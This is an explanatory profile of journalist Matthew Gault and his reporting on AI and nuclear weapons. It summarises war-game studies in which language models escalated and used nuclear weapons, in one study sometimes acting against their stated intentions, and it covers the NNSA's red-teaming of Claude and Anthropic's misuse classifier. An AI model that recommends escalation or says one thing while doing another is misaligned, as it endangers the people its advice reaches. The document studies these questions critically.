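# Matthew Gault: His Career and His Reporting on War, Nuclear Weapons and AI

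## Who is Matthew Gault, and how did his career develop?

Matthew Gault is an American journalist who writes about war, weapons and technology. His work has appeared at War Is Boring, Reuters, The New York Times, Vice's technology site Motherboard, Gizmodo, The Verge, WIRED and 404 Media. He also co-hosts Angry Planet, a conflict podcast that has run since 2015. In 2025 the Outrider Foundation, a nonprofit in Madison, Wisconsin, gave him a two-year fellowship to report on artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons.

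That fellowship is the main reason readers who follow AI risk come across his name. He came to the subject through his reporting on weapons, and had already covered the military for more than seven years when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### War Is Boring and War College

Gault holds a bachelor's degree in English from the University of North Texas, according to Talking Biz News, a trade site that tracks journalists' job moves. Early in his career he worked at War Is Boring, a national security site run by the military correspondent David Axe. Axe began it in 2007 as a web comic about the conflicts he covered, then used the name for a blog that Small Wars Journal's *War is Boring* describes as covering everything "from drones to AKs, high technology to low politics". The name was partly a joke and partly an observation that war consists more of politics, paperwork and logistics than of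 combat. The site became known for its reporting on the defense industry. In 2015 Axe obtained a test pilot's leaked report that the F-35, the Pentagon's new fighter, could not outmaneuver an older F-16 in a mock dogfight.

Gault was a contributing editor there, and The Daily Beast still identified him that way when he wrote for it. He remained interested in paperwork, and much of his later work explains procedures, such as who has to approve a strike or which room officials must sit in to discuss one.

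In 2015, Medium, the publishing platform that funded War Is Boring, slashed the site's budget, and most of the staff lost their jobs. That July, the site and Reuters launched War College, a podcast hosted by Gault and Jason Fields, then an opinion editor at Reuters. Axe left War Is Boring in 2019, and the site later shut down, but the podcast continued.

Angry Planet's *How the AK-74 Became a Fashion Statement*, an episode from the War College years, is a fair example of Gault's early style. The guest, who goes by Calibre Obscura, is an independent researcher who studies the weapons of armed groups in the Middle East, North Africa and Asia. Despite the joking title, the hosts argued that war had changed and that coverage of it had changed too, because outsiders could now follow a conflict through social media and other open sources. Gault later brought his interest in open sources to his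 nuclear reporting, in a Motherboard article on researchers who use satellite images and footage of military parades to estimate how many warheads each country has.

Gault now covers AI and nuclear weapons together. The show had covered both by 2019, but in separate episodes. In June of that year, Gault and Fields released an episode on what the US Army had taught them about war robots and the use of AI to find targets in very large cities. Eight weeks later, they released "Nuclear Sponges and the New Nuclear Arms Race". "Nuclear sponge" is a nickname for the missile fields of the American interior, which would absorb an enemy's warheads in a war.

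### Angry Planet

War College eventually became Angry Planet. The old name remains in the show's web address and in the text of older episodes, and the credits now name only Gault and Fields as its creators, producers and hosts. By May 2026, *Angry Planet* (Gault and Fields, 2015) had 499 episodes totaling about 350 hours. Subscribers can pay for a version without advertisements, and Gault also writes a newsletter under the same name. In *New Nuke Tests and a Dictator's Sci-Fi Drip* (2024), he told the newsletter's paying readers about two test flights in one week of unarmed Minuteman III missiles, which carry nuclear warheads in wartime.

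Episodes are long interviews, usually with a reporter, an academic or a former official, and the show defines conflict broadly. In 2025, Gault and Fields discussed on *Angry Planet* who might succeed Xi Jinping, the history of Deadwood, South Dakota, and the internet memes that Charlie Kirk's killer scratched onto shell casings. AI became a more frequent topic. Two Associated Press reporters, Garance Burke and Michael Biesecker, described how the Israeli military used commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI to sort data, translate Arabic and help pick targets in Gaza. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, talked about data centers and autonomous weapons. The writer Max Read discussed Rationalism, the Silicon Valley movement associated with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an episode titled "The Cult of Rationalism in Silicon Valley". Listeners who work on AI safety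 are likely to find the show unsympathetic.

Gault is open about his politics on the show. In September 2025 he interviewed the ABC correspondent John Quiñones about Vanessa Guillén, a soldier whose murder at Fort Hood in 2020 led the Army to change how it investigates sexual harassment. That morning Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had given a speech attacking anonymous complaints and the military's definition of bullying. When Gault asked about the speech, an ABC publicist interrupted the recording to stop the question, and the next day ABC asked him to cut the exchange. He left it in and told listeners that he had "pushed back, but not hard enough" and that he considered Hegseth's policies a regression.

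Fields has moved from journalism to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank in Washington. When the show featured two members of a commission that wants a separate US military branch for cyber warfare, it disclosed in the episode notes that the foundation was a partner in the commission.

### Motherboard, and who can launch a nuclear weapon

Gault wrote for Motherboard as a freelancer and contributing editor for more than five years before he joined its staff. The Talking Biz News notice of the hire is undated, but it uses his podcast's earlier name, War College, so he got the job before the show was renamed. He covered a wide range of subjects. Around the turn of 2024, his VICE page listed stories about a B-1B bomber crash, The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, and a card-game publisher that denied using AI art and then admitted it.

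One article from those weeks also explains how the United States would start a nuclear war. On January 1, 2024, Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defense, went into intensive care after complications from an elective procedure. The Pentagon kept quiet about it. Austin's deputy, Kathleen Hicks, took over his duties from a vacation in Puerto Rico without knowing why. When the news came out, two Republicans on the armed services committees, Representative Don Bacon and Senator Tom Cotton, said the silence had put the nuclear deterrent at risk. Cotton called the secretary "the key link in the chain of command", including for nuclear orders.

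The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, as Gault explained in VICE's *GOP Lawmakers Reveal They Don't Know How Launching Nukes Works*. This rule, called sole authority, is the basis of US nuclear command and control, which is the people, procedures and equipment used to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send the order. Hans Kristensen, who tracks arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, took Gault through the steps. The president's order goes straight to the military command center at the Pentagon, where officers check that it came from the president and relay it to the commands and units that hold the weapons. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar at the Middlebury Institute, compared the process to ordering a pizza from a menu, except that the pizza would take longer to arrive. The president would probably consult the defense secretary first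 but does not have to, and the secretary has no vote. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could therefore be unconscious in the hospital without affecting the president's power to launch.

The mistake is easy to make because the secretary is in the chain of command for every other military matter. Kristensen thought he should be in the chain for nuclear strikes too, at least when the United States would be striking first or making limited use of nuclear weapons. So Bacon and Cotton had wrongly described the existing system, but their description was close to the system that Gault's own expert would prefer.

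Gault was right on the central point. The War Zone also consulted a specialist for *Does The President Need The Defense Secretary To Launch A Nuclear Strike?* and called the lawmakers' nuclear worries "technically unwarranted", though it granted that confusion over a defense secretary's whereabouts would be bad in a crisis. Gault, too, called the secrecy highly concerning. He was less precise on a side detail, writing that the Pentagon never informed President Biden, whereas Bacon's complaint was that the White House did not know for three days.

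### After Vice

Motherboard did not last much longer in that form. Vice Media went into bankruptcy in 2023 and announced in February 2024 that it would stop publishing on its website and cut hundreds of jobs. Four of Gault's Motherboard colleagues had already left to start their own company. Ghost's *404 Media* names them as former editor-in-chief Jason Koebler, Emanuel Maiberg, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox.

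By spring 2025 Gault was writing for Gizmodo, where he covered a study on the problems of shooting down missiles, the software that ties foreign buyers of the F-35 to its maker, and research by MIT and OpenAI into how chatbots make people feel. He was also freelancing for The Verge, and both outlets ran his work on the Signal affair of March 2025. Senior officials had planned an air strike on Yemen in a Signal group chat and accidentally added the editor of The Atlantic.

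*Here's what military planning usually looks like*, which Gault (2025) wrote for The Verge, compares the Signal chat with the procedure that officials had bypassed. They are supposed to hold such talks in a guarded, windowless room lined to block sound and radio signals, and to hand over their phones and smart watches at the door. Officials in different places talk between such rooms over government lines. Signal's encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but not if a foreign intelligence service has already broken into one of them or someone is reading over the owner's shoulder.

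Seven weeks earlier, Gault had used the same method in an article titled *How close is Elon Musk to controlling a nuclear weapon?* Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had just gained access to computer systems at the Department of Energy, which maintains the country's warheads through its National Nuclear Security Administration. The energy secretary denied on television that the team could see atomic secrets.

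Gault answered that Musk was not close. Launching a weapon requires people who are physically with it, either missile crews who turn keys or a submarine crew that prepares and fires. The command systems run on a closed network with no link to the internet, and parts of them date from the 1960s and 1970s. The Air Force did not stop using eight-inch floppy disks in some of its nuclear computers until 2019. Even if another country fired first, the president would have to decide to retaliate, and several officers would have to carry out the order.

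Specialists call this arrangement a human in the loop, meaning that a person must make a given decision, in this case whether to use nuclear weapons. It guards against hackers and computer faults, but much less against deception. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy at the Stevens Institute of Technology, told Gault that Musk's best route to a launch would be to fool Trump into thinking a nuclear war was about to start. Because the president has sole authority to order a launch, a deceiver would not need to convince anyone else.

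Much of the article's reassurance comes from an anonymous State Department employee, which is a little odd because that department does not operate the weapons. Wellerstein's agreement that the current systems are too old to hack is more convincing. Gault exaggerated when he wrote that the American arsenal could end all life on Earth several times over. Even the most pessimistic studies of nuclear winter predict famine on an enormous scale, but not the end of all life.

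Since then 404 Media has been his most regular outlet. Outrider describes him as a freelancer who contributes there regularly. In late November 2026 his author page there listed 211 posts, which mixed nuclear reporting with other subjects. The newest were about a data center that the University of Michigan is planning with a nuclear weapons laboratory, part of a long series, and about voters who had rejected data centers in the midterm elections. Other recent posts covered decades of television panic over the Grand Theft Auto games and a South Carolina man who left his sleeping six-year-old in a Target parking lot to keep his place in a line for Pokémon cards. Older posts covered the Doomsday Clock, Texans fighting a 6,000-acre nuclear-powered data center, and Gault's own attempt to replace his friends with AI because they wouldn't play a video game with him.

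### The Outrider fellowship

Outrider named Gault one of its 2025 fellows, most of whom work at large newsrooms such as TIME, USA Today and The New York Times. Its website lists one of his WIRED articles, *Nuclear Experts Say Mixing AI and Nuclear Weapons Is Inevitable* (2025), as a fellowship story. In August 2025, Outrider (2025) announced a second fellow for AI and nuclear weapons, Joshua Keating of Vox.

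Outrider has policy aims, and its donors have goals for the work they fund. Outrider supports storytelling about nuclear threats and climate change, and says it works with journalists to explain "how smart policy can sustain a safe and livable planet". Chang (2024), in the Prospect Hill Foundation's notice *Outrider Foundation*, lists a $75,000 grant to Outrider's journalism program under nuclear disarmament and nonproliferation. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Outrider Foundation Inc* (2025) describes a two-year grant to train journalists in nuclear issues, which it says get little coverage, partly because they are so technical. The grant is also meant to "boost the media coverage of Carnegie nuclear security grantees", who are experts Carnegie already funds. It covers workshops and access to experts, and the description does not mention Gault's fellowship.

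However, Outrider's *Projects* promises that every fellow is autonomous and every newsroom independent. At Vox or TIME, an editor with no stake in Outrider's aims reviews the work before it is published, as WIRED's editors did with Gault's article there. But Outrider lists him as "Reporter, Angry Planet", and at Angry Planet he is his own publisher. None of this shows that Outrider has altered any of his copy. If the money does influence his work, it most likely affects the choice of subjects and experts, so readers have reason to notice whom he quotes.

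Gault set out his plans in Angry Planet's *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace*, named after Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem about a world where computers look after people and animals. The day after he learned of the fellowship, he wrote, the Department of Energy declared on social media that "AI is the next Manhattan Project". He started out skeptical and with many questions. He wanted to know what General Anthony Cotton, the head of US nuclear forces, means by AI when he calls for it to be part of the arsenal's systems. He asked whether Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, uses large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind ChatGPT, in defense work, and whether the military's versions would make things up as ChatGPT does. He also asked whether AI could do some good, such as monitoring missile silos and enrichment plants under a future arms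 treaty, and whether Dead Hand, the Soviet system for striking back after the country's leaders were dead, had been an early AI.

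## What has he reported about AI in nuclear command and the Pentagon?

Gault's plans for the fellowship included finding out what generals mean by AI and whether the military's chatbots make things up. He took up the first question in an August 2025 WIRED article about nuclear experts who expect AI to enter the arsenal's systems. The second came up in his December 404 Media article about a chatbot site the Pentagon had just opened to its whole workforce.

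Both articles relate to how language models behave when people let them make decisions in a war. Motherboard covered an early experiment on this in February 2024, and Semafor credits Vice with reporting it first.

### Language models in war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put five language models in charge of invented countries. Each simulation had eight nations, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns of one day each. On each turn, every nation wrote its private reasoning, then chose up to three actions from a list that ran from trade talks to nuclear attack. It could also send unlimited messages. A separate model summarized the consequences for everyone. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention that it was a simulation.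 They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

The researchers then gave every action a score, from minus 2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the two weeks. All of them built up their militaries, although disarmament was an option. In the scenario without a crisis, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. That is an increase of 156 percent, although the researchers and Vice both reported it as 256 percent.

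By contrast, the models varied widely in how often they took nuclear actions. The figures below give those actions as a share of all the actions each model took.

| Model | No opening crisis | Invasion | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 0.13% | 0.17% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 7.09% | 6.71% |

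GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained with human feedback to be safe and follow instructions. It also produced the lines that made the study famous, such as "We have it! Let's use it!" and "I just want peace in the world". Vice told readers what kind of model this was, but based its headline on the second line. Rivera and colleagues reported GPT-4-Base's results separately because it was unlike the models that companies deploy. The ordinary GPT-4 never used a nuclear weapon in 30 games.

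Vice also cut short a quotation, reporting that average scores were higher at the end of the games than at the start in every group but omitting that most of those differences were not statistically significant. The story was more careful about the models' stated motives. It warned that such systems do not really think or decide, so a line about wanting peace explains little about why the model attacked. The researchers guessed, without testing the idea, that the models had learned from scholarship that covers how wars escalate much more than how they calm down.

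Kenneth Payne, a professor of defence studies at King's College London, later ran a more elaborate game with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers to rank their severity. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more violent one, and only that side knew.

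The study's 95 percent figure has been given two meanings. *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026), a news summary, gives it as the share of games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Payne's paper and King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), give it as the share in which both sides made nuclear threats or put their forces on alert. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent, for a total of 32 of the 42 sides in the tournament. That is enough for at least one side to have done so in 20 of the 21 games, so the two meanings can both be correct. Payne's essay for King's College London also describes tactical use in almost all of the games.

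All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, but the program raised both to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war on purpose, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the 2024 study, has described a similar pattern in a remark quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*: "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation."

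Neither game resembles a real command system. No language model sits between the American president and the missile crews, offering strike options. The rules of a game can also produce the result. *AI Goes Nuclear* reports that a senior researcher at the defense think tank RAND asked whether Payne's design had rewarded escalation. All his games did end with a winner, most by knockout. The prompt in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) goes much further in rewarding escalation. In it, the model advises the only country with nuclear weapons, whose leaders expect to win, and a launch eliminates the other side and wins at once. A model that recommends launching may simply be choosing the winning move under those rules.

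Other simulations have had less dramatic results. In those described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a side that used nuclear weapons usually did so when it was about to lose a conventional campaign, and the use often stayed limited.

The games are better evidence about how models would advise officials. If a model is passive in one scenario and resorts to nuclear weapons in another, good behavior in a single test does little to show what it would recommend in a real crisis. Rivera and colleagues worried that officials might come to act on a model's advice with so little thought that the model was in effect making the decisions. Payne told an interviewer that he did not think anyone was realistically handing launch decisions to machines.

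### The Chicago meeting

In July 2025, Nobel laureates and nuclear experts met in Chicago to discuss how to prevent a nuclear war, and Gault went to ask the experts about AI. He talked to about a dozen people, including Mallory Stewart, a former assistant secretary of state for arms control. In Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* he wrote that their answers "were not comforting". They told him that governments would inevitably mix AI with nuclear weapons and were probably already doing so. The prediction is in the headline of the article he published in WIRED that August.

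They were far less sure what form the mixing would take. This weakens the prediction, because "AI" can mean a program that cleans up radar images or a chatbot that briefs the president. General Cotton's call for AI in the arsenal's systems doesn't clarify this either.

The experts did agree that people should keep control of the decision to launch. The laureates' declaration took the same position and added a two-person rule, so that no one could act alone. American missile crews already follow such a rule, but the president can order a launch alone. If the rule also covered the president's order, it would end that sole authority, a much bigger change than keeping software out of the launch chain. It would also make the deception Alex Wellerstein had described to Gault harder to carry out.

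Mixing AI with nuclear systems is more inevitable for some jobs than others. The case is easiest to make for early warning, because computers have sorted data from radars and satellites for decades and machine learning is a small step from there. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, whose guests include Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, the hosts list early warning among the nuclear systems that AI is starting to enter. The danger is a convincing false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was wrong. An officer who has learned to trust a very accurate system might find it harder to make that decision.

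It is also hard to keep AI out of analysis, partly because AI can become part of nuclear planning without anyone deciding that it should. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, reported that experts were most troubled by how difficult it had become to separate decisions about nuclear targets and escalation from decisions about conventional ones. A tool that the military buys for ordinary targeting can therefore influence a nuclear crisis. In September 2025, a month after Gault's article, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh that, as far as his group could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how AI should be used in nuclear command.

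AI control of the launch decision itself does not look inevitable. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Their agreement is a political promise, and neither country can verify that the other is keeping it, but it is easy to keep because leaders have few reasons to give this power away. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, argues that no government is likely to hand over the launch decision, now or later, but that AI will raise the risk in other ways, by feeding arms races and human miscalculation.

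American officials were still giving similar assurances in 2026. Joshua Keating, Outrider's other fellow on the subject, told Lawfare in July that several people at Los Alamos had assured him they were not building Skynet, the murderous network in the Terminator films. A former head of US nuclear forces had likewise denied building WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a war in the film WarGames. Few specialists were expecting either machine. The public promises are clearest about launch, where AI is least likely to be used, and much vaguer about warning and analysis, where it is already coming into use.

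### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a website called GenAI.mil and invited all its military personnel, civilian staff and contractors to use it. Some of them thought the invitation might be a cybersecurity test, according to an article on Joint Base San Antonio's website. Posters around the building and an email from Pete Hegseth persuaded them it was real.

Gault covered the launch in 404 Media's *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'*. He concluded from the press releases that the site was a custom interface for Google's Gemini that could handle sensitive but not classified information. Hegseth had called it "the future of American warfare" in a video. Gault compared that claim with the uses Hegseth listed, which were research, formatting documents and analyzing video, and described them as "office work, basically."

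The officials around Hegseth were just as excited. In the War Department press release, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called AI "America's next Manifest Destiny", after the 19th-century belief that God meant Americans to settle the West. Michael told reporters that three million people would have AI on their desktops for the first time by the end of the week. Gault pointed out that the Pentagon had been running its own language model since 2024. GenAI.mil was also offline when he published.

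His description of the product is accurate. Nuclear war plans are classified and the command systems run on a closed network, so a chatbot limited to unclassified material had no direct role in either. But Michael also said that the department would add other companies' models and later move to classified data. Military analysis also involves a lot of office work, and when a staff officer has a chatbot summarize a stack of reports, its output determines what the officer's boss will read.

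So it matters whether the answers are true. The department claimed in its press release that connecting Gemini to Google Search made it reliable and "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots present as fact. Gault objected that Google's results now include plenty of machine-written errors. He went too far in calling search nearly unusable, and a chatbot that can look things up has an advantage over one that relies on memory. But he was right that connecting a chatbot to search doesn't fix errors in the sources it finds, and the department itself promised only fewer hallucinations.

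The first part of Michael's plan took almost nine months. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune that the department added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, to the site on August 31, 2026. Lopez described them as an addition to Gemini, which stayed on the site, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article for the Pentagon's news service. When Rivera and colleagues wrote up their war games in January 2024, they had to explain why it mattered how OpenAI's models behaved in a war, because by their account the company's rules then prohibited military uses.

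## What has he reported about AI companies and the nuclear weapons laboratories?

In August 2025, four months before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, helped Anthropic keep nuclear weapons knowledge away from customers using its chatbot, Claude. That October, in the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, Gault (2025) asked whether the safeguard would work and reported a serious doubt about whether Claude had any such knowledge to protect.

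### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

A private company has trouble judging whether its chatbot's answers about nuclear weapons are dangerous, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic therefore let NNSA staff spend a year trying to get harmful answers from Claude in a secure environment. The agency then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, keeping the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts harmful conversations from harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email.

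Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) gave the classifier's accuracy in testing as 96 percent, which is the share of all test prompts, dangerous and harmless, that it labeled correctly (96.2 percent before rounding). Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, and the agency checked the results. The classifier caught a slightly lower share of the dangerous prompts, 94.8 percent, so it missed about one in 19. It flagged none of the harmless ones.

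Those numbers are consistent only if about 73 percent of the test prompts were dangerous, a far higher share than in real traffic. A classifier that never flagged anything would have scored about 27 percent on this test and nearly 100 percent on ordinary conversations, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of the tool's usefulness. False alarms matter more, because harmless conversations far outnumber dangerous ones.

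The classifier raised no false alarms in the test, but in real use it flagged some people who were only discussing events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. At the time, the company called the classifier an experimental addition and ran it on only a percentage of Claude's traffic.

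Anthropic defends the safeguard by arguing that AI models are becoming more capable and the same physics applies to reactors and bombs, so a company should watch for misuse without refusing to help engineering students. Heidy Khlaaf, the head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a think tank critical of the industry, objected in Gault's article that a model never trained on nuclear secrets contains none to protect.

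She is right about secrets in the strict sense. Her objection also affects how to read the NNSA's year of testing, whose findings Anthropic left out of its announcement. If the testers got no dangerous information out of Claude, that may be because the model contained none.

But a chatbot could help a bomb maker without knowing any secrets. The basic science is 80 years old and much of it is public, and a model can gather scattered facts and explain them to a beginner. It is unclear how much this would help, since the hardest part of building a bomb is getting the plutonium or enriched uranium. Anthropic's evidence shows that the classifier recognizes the kinds of conversation that worry the NNSA, but not that Claude would have been much use to a bomb maker without it. The better argument for the classifier is that it is a fairly cheap precaution against later models, which may be able to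 work out things that weren't in their training.

Khlaaf's objection has less force inside the weapons laboratories, because people there can type secrets into a model that wasn't trained on them. Axios reported that Anthropic and the NNSA had also been looking for safe ways to use Claude in top secret environments. Los Alamos has partnered with OpenAI to use the company's most advanced models in its research, and with the chipmaker Nvidia to build two supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Gault mentioned both deals in one sentence of a November 2025 article. One question he had set himself at the start of his fellowship was whether Los Alamos uses large language models in defense work. The laboratory does use them, but he did not establish whether its weapons designers do.

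### The Ypsilanti data center

The November article, 404 Media's *A Small Town Is Fighting a $1.2 Billion AI Datacenter*, began his longest-running story. The University of Michigan and Los Alamos want to build a computing facility near Ypsilanti, Michigan, 1,500 miles from the laboratory. Ypsilanti's city council had just voted to oppose it, but the proposed site was in Ypsilanti Township, a separate community that almost surrounds the city, and the Township's board had not yet joined the opposition.

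Gault found it odd when the university pointed this out, but he mixed up the two places himself in a March 2026 article, and 404 Media published a correction. The corrected version still gives the Township a population of about 20,000, which is the city's population. The 2020 census counted about 55,000 people in the Township.

The Township's leaders gradually came to oppose the data center outright. In December 2025 the university's president, Grasso (2025), wrote to Representative Debbie Dingell that the Township had said it preferred another site, the American Center for Mobility, a proving ground for self-driving cars. Brenda Stumbo, the Township supervisor, later admitted that she and her colleagues had known little about data centers at first. She thanked the residents who had warned them not to trust the university, according to 404 Media's *We Will Fight to Our Very Last Breath*.

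| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The university and Los Alamos announce an "AI research facility" |
| October 21, 2025 | The city council of Ypsilanti votes to oppose it |
| January 2026 | Los Alamos confirms that it would use the facility for weapons research |
| April 22, 2026 | The local water utility suspends new service to data centers for 12 months |
| June 16, 2026 | The Township board vows to fight the project |
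| August 2026 | The university chooses a 144-acre site on Textile Road |
| August 18, 2026 | The Township board halts major electrical projects for 180 days |
| September 9, 2026 | The university holds a town hall for residents |
| November 19, 2026 | The university's regents approve construction, 7–1 |
| October–November 2026 | Mailers call the project a "research computing center" |

### What it would compute

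The plan Gault described in 2025 had two parts, one for classified federal research and one for unclassified work by students and faculty. He asked the university and the laboratory whether the facility's data would serve nuclear weapons science in any way, and neither answered.

In April, Gault quoted Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos, in 404 Media's *Community Votes to Deny Water to Nuclear Weapons Data Center*. Fitch had told The Michigan Daily, the student newspaper, at a public open house that one of the laboratory's two computers would handle "secret restricted data", a category that covers weapon designs. He said that computer would work for the nuclear weapons program, though not exclusively.

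Steven Ceccio, the engineering professor who leads the project, calls the weapons work stewardship. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and its laboratories now use simulations to check that old warheads are still safe and would still work. But laboratories also use simulations to design new warheads. Gault pointed out that the Pentagon wants new kinds of nuclear weapons and that Trump's 2027 budget proposal nearly doubled the money for making warhead cores. Residents can therefore correctly object that the computers may help someone make a weapon elsewhere, even if the university truthfully promises that nobody will make one in the Township.

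Los Alamos did not attend the September town hall, but it made a similar concession in a letter for the event. Gault (2026), in *'We Did Not Invite You.' Citizens Rage at Town Hall*, reported that Los Alamos acknowledged a role for the facility in weapons research and development. The laboratory also promised that no plutonium would come to Michigan and listed its research on wildfires, disease and the power grid.

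Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much of the computing would go to weapons. Gault looked at Los Alamos's 2026 budget request of $5.79 billion, with 84 percent for nuclear weapons and $40 million for science. The request is good evidence of the laboratory's priorities, but it doesn't show how the laboratory would divide its time on these machines.

A student told the regents that Los Alamos would use 90 percent of the project, and Gault quoted the number without checking it. Fitch had put the laboratory's section at 55 megawatts. Giella (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* that the whole site would have 50 megawatts at first and possibly 100 later. If Fitch was describing the 100-megawatt plan, the laboratory's share would be closer to half. Grasso has told Dingell that Los Alamos has not committed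 any money.

### The arguments over the site

In its mailers, the university insists that the project is "NOT a commercial data center". It promises 300 union construction jobs and research on cancer treatments, and says the site won't support streaming or social media. In *University of Michigan Mailer Promises Its Data Center Isn't Really a Data Center*, Gault (2026) treated this as an attempt to rename an unpopular building. He had a point, since a large building full of computers is a data center whoever owns it, and the university used to call this one an AI research facility.

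The facility's size is a fairer point in the university's favor. In The University Record's *A closer look at Los Alamos, U-M research facility*, Ceccio said that it would need less than a tenth of the power of many commercial ones. At the town hall, he compared it with OpenAI's 1.4-gigawatt project in nearby Saline Township. A man named Andy, who said he worked in data centers around the country, replied that Saline was an aberration and that Ypsilanti's would be among the largest compared with the average American data center. Both comparisons can be correct, but Andy's is more useful to residents who worry about noise and generators, because their alternative is the land as it is now.

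Gault covered the water dispute in 404 Media's *University Claims Withholding Water From Nuclear Weapons Data Center Is 'Unlawfully Discriminatory'*. In April 2026 the university objected in a letter to the proposed moratorium. It argued that a utility may refuse service only for reasons such as a documented shortage, and that this one had none. It cited the utility's own director, who had said that 200,000 gallons a day would fit within a capacity of 8 to 10 million. Gault obtained the letter, which the news site MLive had reported first.

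By then the 200,000 figure was out of date. Ceccio had estimated 500,000 gallons in February, and by November the university was allowing for up to 650,000. Even 650,000 gallons would be at most about 8 percent of the capacity in the letter, so the university's claim that there is enough water looks sound. But its estimate had more than tripled, which is a reasonable argument for the long-term study the utility wanted.

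Gault's coverage of the water vote contains two mistakes. In April he wrote that the Township's trustees had imposed the moratorium, but according to Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information* page, they asked for it on April 15 and the utility adopted it a week later. In later articles he described the university's legal threat as a response to the moratorium, although he had reported in May that the letter making the threat arrived the day before the vote.

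A resident named Sarah suggested the electricity moratorium at a Township meeting in March. She proposed stopping new substations because the power company had to follow local law, even if the university might not. The board unanimously approved the moratorium five months later, as Gault reported in 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium*. He accurately called it a delaying tactic, but he wrongly described Los Alamos's scientists in the article as the Pentagon's, when the laboratory belongs to the Department of Energy.

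The moratoriums may not stop the building, because they expire before construction is due to start. The one on electrical projects ends in February 2027 and the one on water in April 2027, and the university does not plan to start construction until late 2027. Gault had reported in April 2026 that the partners would break ground the following week, but in July the university was still telling Dingell that it was evaluating sites (University of Michigan, 2026).

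Some residents also fear that the facility would make them a military target. Douglas Winters, the Township's attorney, pointed out that Iranian drones had disabled Amazon servers in the Middle East, and called the planned building the brains of nuclear weapons work. 404 Media's *Tiny Township Fears Iran Drone Strikes Because of New Nuclear Weapons Datacenter* covers this argument at length. The argument is the weakest of the objections, because Michigan is much farther from Iran than the Gulf is, and computers that model warheads contribute little to a war already under way. The university has denied that the site would be a high-value target.

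The same article quotes Jay Coghlan, who runs the watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, as saying that AI went to "escalation and nuclear war 95 percent of the time" in recent war games. Gault did not challenge the remark, although the figure appears to come from Kenneth Payne's war games, in which all-out nuclear war was rare.

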